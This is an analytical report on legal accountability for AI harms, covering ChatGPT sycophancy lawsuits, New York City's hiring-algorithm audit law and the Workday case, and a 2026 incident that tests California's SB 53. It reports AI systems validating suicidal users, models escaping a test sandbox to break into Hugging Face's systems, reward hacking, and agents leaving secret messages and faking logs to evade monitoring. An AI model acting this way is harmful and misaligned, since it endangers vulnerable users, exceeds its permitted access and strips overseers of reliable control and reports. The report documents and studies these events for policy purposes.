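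Causation is hard for the families to prove. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users then, so that is 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would have died whatever ChatGPT had written, so a conversation before a death is, by itself, weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. The text of the conversations is better evidence, because a jury can read whether the model encouraged someone or tried to get them help. The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but much less if the same model was validating the suicidal thoughts.

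The National Law Review raises another obstacle. A plaintiff claiming defective design often has to describe a safer design the company could have used, and nobody can point to the line of code that produced a particular answer. Describing a safer design may be easier for sycophancy, because OpenAI traced the April failure to its choice of reward signals and had a less sycophantic version ready to restore. A plaintiff could argue that a different mix of rewards was the safer design, without explaining how the model chose each word.

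### What OpenAI changed, and when

| Date | OpenAI's changes | Legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Releases and withdraws the sycophantic update | |
| Early August 2025 | Replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restores it for paying users | |
| 26 August 2025 | Publishes plans for better safeguards | The Raines sue |
| September 2025 | Introduces parental controls on the 29th | The Federal Trade Commission questions OpenAI and six other chatbot companies |
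| October 2025 | Reports results of retraining GPT-5 on conversations with people in distress | |
| November 2025 | | Seven more suits |
| January 2026 | Starts predicting which users are under 18 | |
| February 2026 | Retires GPT-4o on the 13th | A judge coordinates 12 suits on the 3rd |
| June 2026 | | Florida sues |
| October 2026 | | Eight more states sue |

The parental controls let parents limit what ChatGPT tells their teenagers about subjects such as dieting and sex. OpenAI also announced a procedure for escalating conversations about self-harm, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025). The controls work only if a family links a parent's account to the child's. Age prediction is meant to cover the other teenagers. It estimates a user's age from signs such as how they use their account, and applies stricter settings to anyone who seems to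 be under 18. Like Character.AI's ban, it fails when the system mistakes a minor for an adult.

The retraining is the clearest example of safety training in this case. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reported that unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations fell by 65% to 80%. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI rated 91% of the retrained model's answers as acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. The improvement is probably real, but its size depends heavily on OpenAI's standards, because OpenAI ran the test and defined what was acceptable. Clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

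One of the newest lawsuits raises doubts about whether the changes went far enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him into dark philosophical conversations and did not end them when he expressed suicidal thoughts. No court has tested these allegations, and one death cannot show how often the newer models fail. But if the family's account is accurate, retiring GPT-4o did not remove the danger.

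### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o because only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it on a given day. This is a weak explanation on its own, because OpenAI required users to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for each new chat. Even 0.1% could have been hundreds of thousands of people, many of them deeply attached to it.

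People briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal another reason: OpenAI found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. The plaintiffs' lawyers credit their lawsuits with the decision. These explanations can both be true, since a model that is hard to make safe is also expensive to defend in court.

The lawsuits cannot have given OpenAI the idea of retiring GPT-4o, because it first tried to do so when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued. It reversed that decision within about a day because users were furious. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. Seven more lawsuits followed nine days after that promise, counting from the livestream on 28 October, and OpenAI announced the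 retirement less than three months later. The lawsuits probably gave it a stronger reason to accept a second backlash, though the smaller number of remaining users also made that backlash easier to accept.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement, and one user told the Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. Businesses may pay more for a safer AI model, but many GPT-4o users valued the warmth and agreement that the plaintiffs call a defect, so competition for their subscriptions gave OpenAI a reason to keep those traits. Liability can help by making the company account for harm that its happiest customers do not see. It can also lead the company to withdraw a model that was helping people, and nobody has measured how many people GPT-4o helped or harmed.

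### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. Like the families' lawsuits, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes negligence and product liability claims, but it also relies on the state's consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Florida argues that this was false and that OpenAI knew or should have known.

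A state that sues over deceptive advertising avoids part of the causation problem. It generally has to show that the advertisement was likely to mislead consumers, which is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. It also does not have to wait for a family to find the conversations and hire a lawyer.

Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, damages, and orders that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. Counting one for each of a million Florida users would allow up to $10bn, while counting one for each of 100 advertisements would allow up to $1m, a trivial sum for a company that the complaint values at over $850bn.

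Most of the specific orders concern what OpenAI tells users and what data it collects, so the company could comply with many of them by toning down its advertising and checking ages. Other parts of the complaint are more closely related to safety training. Florida argues that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by following its own scientists' advice on testing and by keeping the safety research teams it dissolved. Florida also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, and a court that agreed could order OpenAI to remove the danger itself.

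Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their suits share lawyers and long identical passages but are in separate state courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states' examples include an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research and app-store ratings that described ChatGPT as suitable for 12- or 13-year-olds. The states also describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways to manipulate users into coming back.

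Suing companies over false promises may encourage them to promise less, as may judging negligence by a company's own commitments. OpenAI's published rule against sycophancy helped outsiders see that it had failed to test for something it considered important, so developers may write vaguer rules. A state can reduce this problem by also suing over the harm, as Florida has done, because a company that promised nothing can still be sued.

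Besides chat, the October suits raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That count could show whether state law applies to a developer's conduct before it releases a product, a question that van der Merwe and colleagues could only illustrate with a hypothetical computer worm.

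### Could a court have acted sooner?

OpenAI began to withdraw the April update three days after finishing the release, too soon for any court to have dealt with it. Courts had more time to deal with GPT-4o itself, which had been available since May 2024, 15 months before the first of these lawsuits. But its sycophancy looked like good service to most users, and when it contributed to a delusion, families and doctors saw a person becoming ill. Someone had to connect the illness to the chatbot before anyone could sue.

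A regulator with the power to require tests before release could have acted earlier. Tests for sycophancy were public, and the regulator could easily have checked whether OpenAI had run one. But it would still have had to think of sycophancy as a danger. In early 2025 OpenAI's own safety work focused on malicious users and catastrophic misuse, and officials might well have had the same priorities.

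OpenAI would probably have started measuring sycophancy without the lawsuits. On 2 May 2025, almost four months before the Raines sued, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let bad behaviour block a launch. When it released GPT-5 that August, also before their suit, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on its tests. Public embarrassment is enough to explain this, although OpenAI already had an example of a chatbot lawsuit in Garcia's case against Character.AI.

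The lawsuits more plausibly affected OpenAI's later safety tests. In May 2025 the company was researching users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT but did not test for it before releasing models. By October, two months after the Raines sued, it had decided to add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests. Press reports about delusional users had also multiplied that summer, so the change cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

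Litigation could still add an independent check on these tests. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the main dispute in the California cases will be over internal safety tests and records of known risks, and advises developers that thorough, documented testing will help them in court. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep testing, as long as it acts on what it finds. Plaintiffs could use an ignored warning against it, as Garcia did with Google's research.

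## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Unlike the families suing OpenAI, who can show a court what ChatGPT wrote, a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has only an email that looks like any fair rejection. New York City tried to expose such bias with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law requires employers to publish a yearly test of their hiring tools, but researchers have found few published tests, and the city did little to look for missing ones in the first two years.

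### Why applicants cannot see the bias

Suppose 100 men and 100 women, equally qualified on average, apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. If the tool had advanced women at the same rate as men, ten more women would have advanced. But none of the 60 rejected women can know whether she is one of those ten. For each of them, the chance that bias kept her from advancing is one in six. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so she would struggle to win on these figures alone, even if everyone agreed the tool was biased.

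Nobody could be sure of that either. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. With 1,000 of each and the same rates, chance would almost never produce it. Detecting the bias therefore takes records on hundreds or thousands of applicants, which the employer and the tool's vendor have but the applicants don't.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites. At least 10 business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and what it will assess.

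The auditor works out a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool advances. The auditor then calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

In the example above, the women's ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. If a tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

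A low impact ratio has no consequences under Local Law 144. In one of the city's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that figure and keep using the tool, although using it might violate other laws against discrimination.

The audit can also make a tool look fairer than it is. It doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Applicants who don't state their sex or race are a further problem, because the city forbids auditors to guess. An invented example shows how much they can matter:

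| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women who stated their sex | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, including 40 who did not | 140 | 55 | 39% | 0.79 |

The published ratio would be 0.90, but the true ratio would be below the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied 116 published audits and found that this kind of missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

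The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. Fines for one tool can therefore total at most about $547,500 a year. Publishing a bad audit result can cost more, because it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. An employer with a biased tool may therefore spend less by breaking the disclosure law than by obeying it.

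### Employers decide whether they are covered

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that employers can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply to them.

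For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers with openings in New York, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

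These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may send notices by email, which the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had complied by no longer using the tools for New York jobs. Whether that reduced discrimination depends on how biased its human recruiters are, and nobody has to publish data on that.

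The audits employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Although the auditors were only giving their impressions, selective publication is the most likely explanation for the difference.

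### Complaints that went astray

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

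The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and how companies posted the results. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17, and nobody has ruled on them. All 32 companies had at least tried to comply, so the Comptroller's review could not show how many others should have published an audit and had not.

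Even an applicant who suspected bias and called the city had little chance of a finding against the employer. If a quarter of calls reach the department and it spots one violation in 17, about 1.5% of justified complaints would lead to a finding. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different exercises, but the chance of an employer being held to account is even lower when applicants who never suspect bias are counted. The city also asks complainants to name the tool, which they can hardly do if the employer never disclosed it.

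The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is not very reassuring, because the department relied on complaints to find violations and could have received very few even if violations were widespread. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

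### A tougher agency

Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's bigger budget, larger staff and new Research and Analytics Division, which can support complex, data-driven investigations. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, which suggests lawyers now take the risk of an investigation more seriously. In a speech around the end of September, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

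So far the department's most visible work has been on other issues. Its proposed new rules concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, and much of its early enforcement has concerned prices and subscriptions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. More investigators should catch more employers that post poor audits, but those that post nothing will be harder to catch as long as each employer decides for itself whether the hiring algorithm law covers it.

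### The lawsuit against Workday

Local Law 144 regulates employers but not the vendors that build most of the tools. A private lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, targets a vendor that sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's AI features screened him out because of his race, age and disability.

Mobley argues that employers made Workday their agent by handing part of their hiring decisions to its software. As their agent, Workday would be liable under the same discrimination laws, although it was not the employer that turned him down. He relies on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The federal court in San Francisco found it plausible that the software takes part in hiring decisions and refused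 to dismiss the case.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action, in which people with the same complaint can join one lawsuit. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's tools allegedly did not recommend. Workday argued that the applicants differed too much, but Lin found them "alike in the central way that matters" (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025). More than 15,000 people joined the action.

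A collective action helps with the one-in-six problem, because the group can use statistics that would prove little about any single member. It also lets applicants demand records from the vendor, and a change to one vendor's software could affect thousands of employers. A collective action doesn't depend on an agency's priorities. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

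Mobley first complained to the Commission in June 2021, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. In 2026 Workday argued that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts have taken. Lin let the claim continue and in July refused an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger classes in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

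Workday opposed those classes on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Employers choose whether to switch on the features in dispute. Workday says that among the employers in the plaintiffs' own accounts of their applications, 112 had switched them on and nearly 500 had not. If that is right, the features were off at about four in five of those employers, and the applicants had no way of knowing.

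Workday adds that applicants received rejections or no reply from both groups of employers. This is weak evidence of fairness, since most job applications fail and the bias would appear only as a difference in rates. The plaintiffs have a more serious problem with the age claim, because the data they obtained doesn't record age and so their expert did not analyse it. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

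### Could better powers find hidden bias?

Local Law 144 is a poor test of what regulation could achieve, because its drafters left out most of the powers that would help. A duty to disclose works only if someone checks, and the city mostly waited for complaints from people who could not know they had been harmed. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer claims to use it, so that employers could no longer avoid an audit by redescribing their hiring process. They also suggest collecting audits centrally in a standard format, which would make a missing audit much easier to notice.

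With random inspections, the city wouldn't need to wait for complaints. If it inspected one employer in 20 each year and fined violators the daily maximum for the whole year, the expected fine for using an unaudited tool would be about $27,000 a year. That might be enough to persuade an employer to get a routine audit, though not to publish a result that could lead to a large discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that it did and that the department rarely used it. Either way, inspectors could start with employers' public websites.

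Inspectors and auditors also need access to data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. An employer's auditor often cannot see the vendor's model or training data. A city has little power over a vendor based elsewhere, but a state or federal regulator could inspect the vendor once instead of thousands of its customers.

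A regulator could also test a tool from outside by submitting thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in age, sex or a name that suggests race. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. An applicant had exposed the bias by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger candidate.

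There is some evidence that such checks work. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment in India by Duflo and colleagues, who assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. This approach is promising for hiring tools because inspectors already know what to calculate. Any vendor with a reason to check can do the same calculation before it sells a tool and adjust the model if the result is bad.

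## The Hugging Face breach and the laws on reporting AI incidents

Just as New York City employers decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them, AI developers in California are the first to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. The first major test of this arrangement came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Nobody was hurt, and a California official later said that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach.

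### The warnings before the breach

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to Hugging Face, the models had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI conceded in a report on 26 August that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. About six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw AI agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

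OpenAI also found that its training may have reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI had rewarded some models after they finished tasks in ways it did not intend, much as it had rewarded GPT-4o for flattery. Users could see the flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI knew about the warnings in May and June. Reporting duties are supposed to give outsiders that kind of information.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500m in annual revenue. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explains that these larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, use outside assessors, and make sure their staff follow the framework. A catastrophe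 means a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage.

SB 53 also applies to unreleased models, but it relies on developers to assess them. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53, and large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for reports. Winshell (2025) objects in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. The law mainly protects people whose job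 is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance might not be protected. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation from large developers.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and a higher maximum fine of $3m for repeat violations. It doesn't take effect until January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, and OpenAI backed both. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes their requirements as stronger than California's, but the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the point that mattered in July, is identical in all three states.

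### Why the breach fell below the threshold

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that definition to the breach. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm.

| Kind of incident | What must also be true | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission | Death or bodily injury results | No |
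| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm results | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | This happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Unclear |

A model that deceives its developer can trigger a report before anyone is hurt, but only if every element is present.

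OpenAI's models got past their restrictions to cheat on a test, which looks like deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception easier to show. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in late August that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a clear way to subvert monitoring.

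OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets SB 53 as excluding that kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out the deception, and as far as they know, OpenAI had not set out to see whether its models would attack a real company. Their interpretation fits the wording better. It also makes more sense, because a developer learns nothing alarming about its controls when a model is deceptive in a test designed to make it so, whereas OpenAI learned a great deal about its controls from this incident.

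Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The breach did little financial damage and injured nobody. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk of catastrophe slightly, so a "material" increase has to mean more than that. There is still a decent argument that the breach meets this element, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. An incident can also reveal a large risk without doing much damage, as when two airliners nearly collide.

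The state took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR had not yet described the faked logs, which strengthen the case for reporting. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer has to establish deception and increased risk before it must report, even though reports are meant to help the state find out about such things.

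If the breach had met SB 53's definition, the required report would have added little. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly ten days after the intrusion began, sooner than the law would have required a report. The report would have gone to the state, not the public, and would have needed to include little more than the date and a short summary.

A duty to report the earlier escapes could have mattered more. If a report had been due within fifteen days of the first sightings in late May, an official would have received it by mid-June, about four weeks before the breach. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test, so the report would have helped only if the attorney general had taken an interest, or if OpenAI's managers had treated an escape more seriously once they had to describe it to the state.

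### The state investigations

State attorneys general did not need SB 53 to investigate. MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach* reports that 15 of them asked OpenAI in August to preserve its records and halt certain cybersecurity tests. Alabama, part of that group, opened its own investigation, described in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, and sent OpenAI a subpoena. Alabama was not among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October.

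California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. He sued on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's disclosure. That is fast for this kind of case, although a court may take years to decide it.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about its safety practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta can win on those grounds without proving that the breach was a critical safety incident. Like Iowa's count on agent testing, the suit concerns what a developer does before release.

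California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. This suggests that an investigator with a subpoena may be able to learn more than others had. Members of Congress had demanded records with little success. METR and its partner Redwood Research had OpenAI's permission to investigate, but they covered only 18 days and agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

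California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, which would come to only $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted once. As in Florida's suit, counting violations differently could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. For a company of OpenAI's size, the most important demand is probably for orders that would force it to change how it works.

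OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar incidents soon after the breach. This might help OpenAI in a negligence case, where industry practice matters, but it is a poor answer to the charge of misleading the public. The similar incidents could also be a reason to sue more companies, as four nonprofits had done on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX alongside OpenAI. One of its examples is a false report that an AI agent allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police. Such an incident could do real harm without meeting SB 53's definition.

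### OpenAI's request for a tougher law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

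OpenAI had opposed California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, and did not support SB 53 until after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Its change of mind may be sincere, since the breach was embarrassing and expensive. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks the extra costs of regulation could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. A high threshold could exempt them, as with licensing, and SB 53 already has one for its frameworks.

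OpenAI requested the changes ten days before the legislative session ended, and they do not appear to have passed. Newsom did sign two laws on independent AI audits, AB 1405 and SB 813 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). The laws could eventually give the state better evidence about developers' safety practices, but an audit framework does not by itself require a company to report an escape. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to work on.

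### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, months before the breach, an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework called for in high-risk models. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level.

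OpenAI said that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff.

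The complaint exposed a weakness in making voluntary promises binding. If a developer writes an unclear rule, it can choose the convenient interpretation after building the model, and the state then has to prove that interpretation wrong. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

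The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. California has announced no penalty under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to even a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Reporting still depends on harm, but it doesn't require showing that a model was deceptive.

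A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific and gives developers five days to report their model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify. OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the main model in the breach, because the Act covers models on the European market and this one was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that was also involved. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

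The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20bn could face a fine of $600m, which is 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also share confidential information with foreign governments that agree to protect it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that American officials could learn about incidents this way, with little burden on American companies.

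The EU's AI Act also classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, and requires providers to test those systems and report serious incidents to national authorities. These rules were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards for companies were not ready. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The delay does not affect the duties for general-purpose models, but job applicants in Europe will wait longer for protection from the kind of hidden bias that New York City tried to expose.

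### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can override state AI laws (known as pre-emption) but so far has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already raised the possibility of overriding these laws through its own regulations. In a letter, 24 attorneys general opposed that idea, as announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

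As of September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. At the end of that month, AI executives met Trump and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes companies beginning to adopt the resulting safety framework just as official investigations of them were increasing. The framework is voluntary, so SB 53 remains in force.

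OpenAI hopes that compatible state laws will become a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants Congress to pass mandatory safety standards in early 2027. Depending on its wording, such a law could require far more than SB 53 or replace it with something weaker. Bonta's suit might survive even if Congress replaced SB 53, because it relies on general laws about business practices and nuisance that Congress may not want to override.

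### Unforeseeable, or left out on purpose?

One could take the breach as evidence that law cannot anticipate new failures. Ziosi says that lawmakers who act early may lock in the wrong rules, but that waiting leaves people unprotected. According to Bauer-Kahan, no developer had a model that met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when California passed the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, says the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

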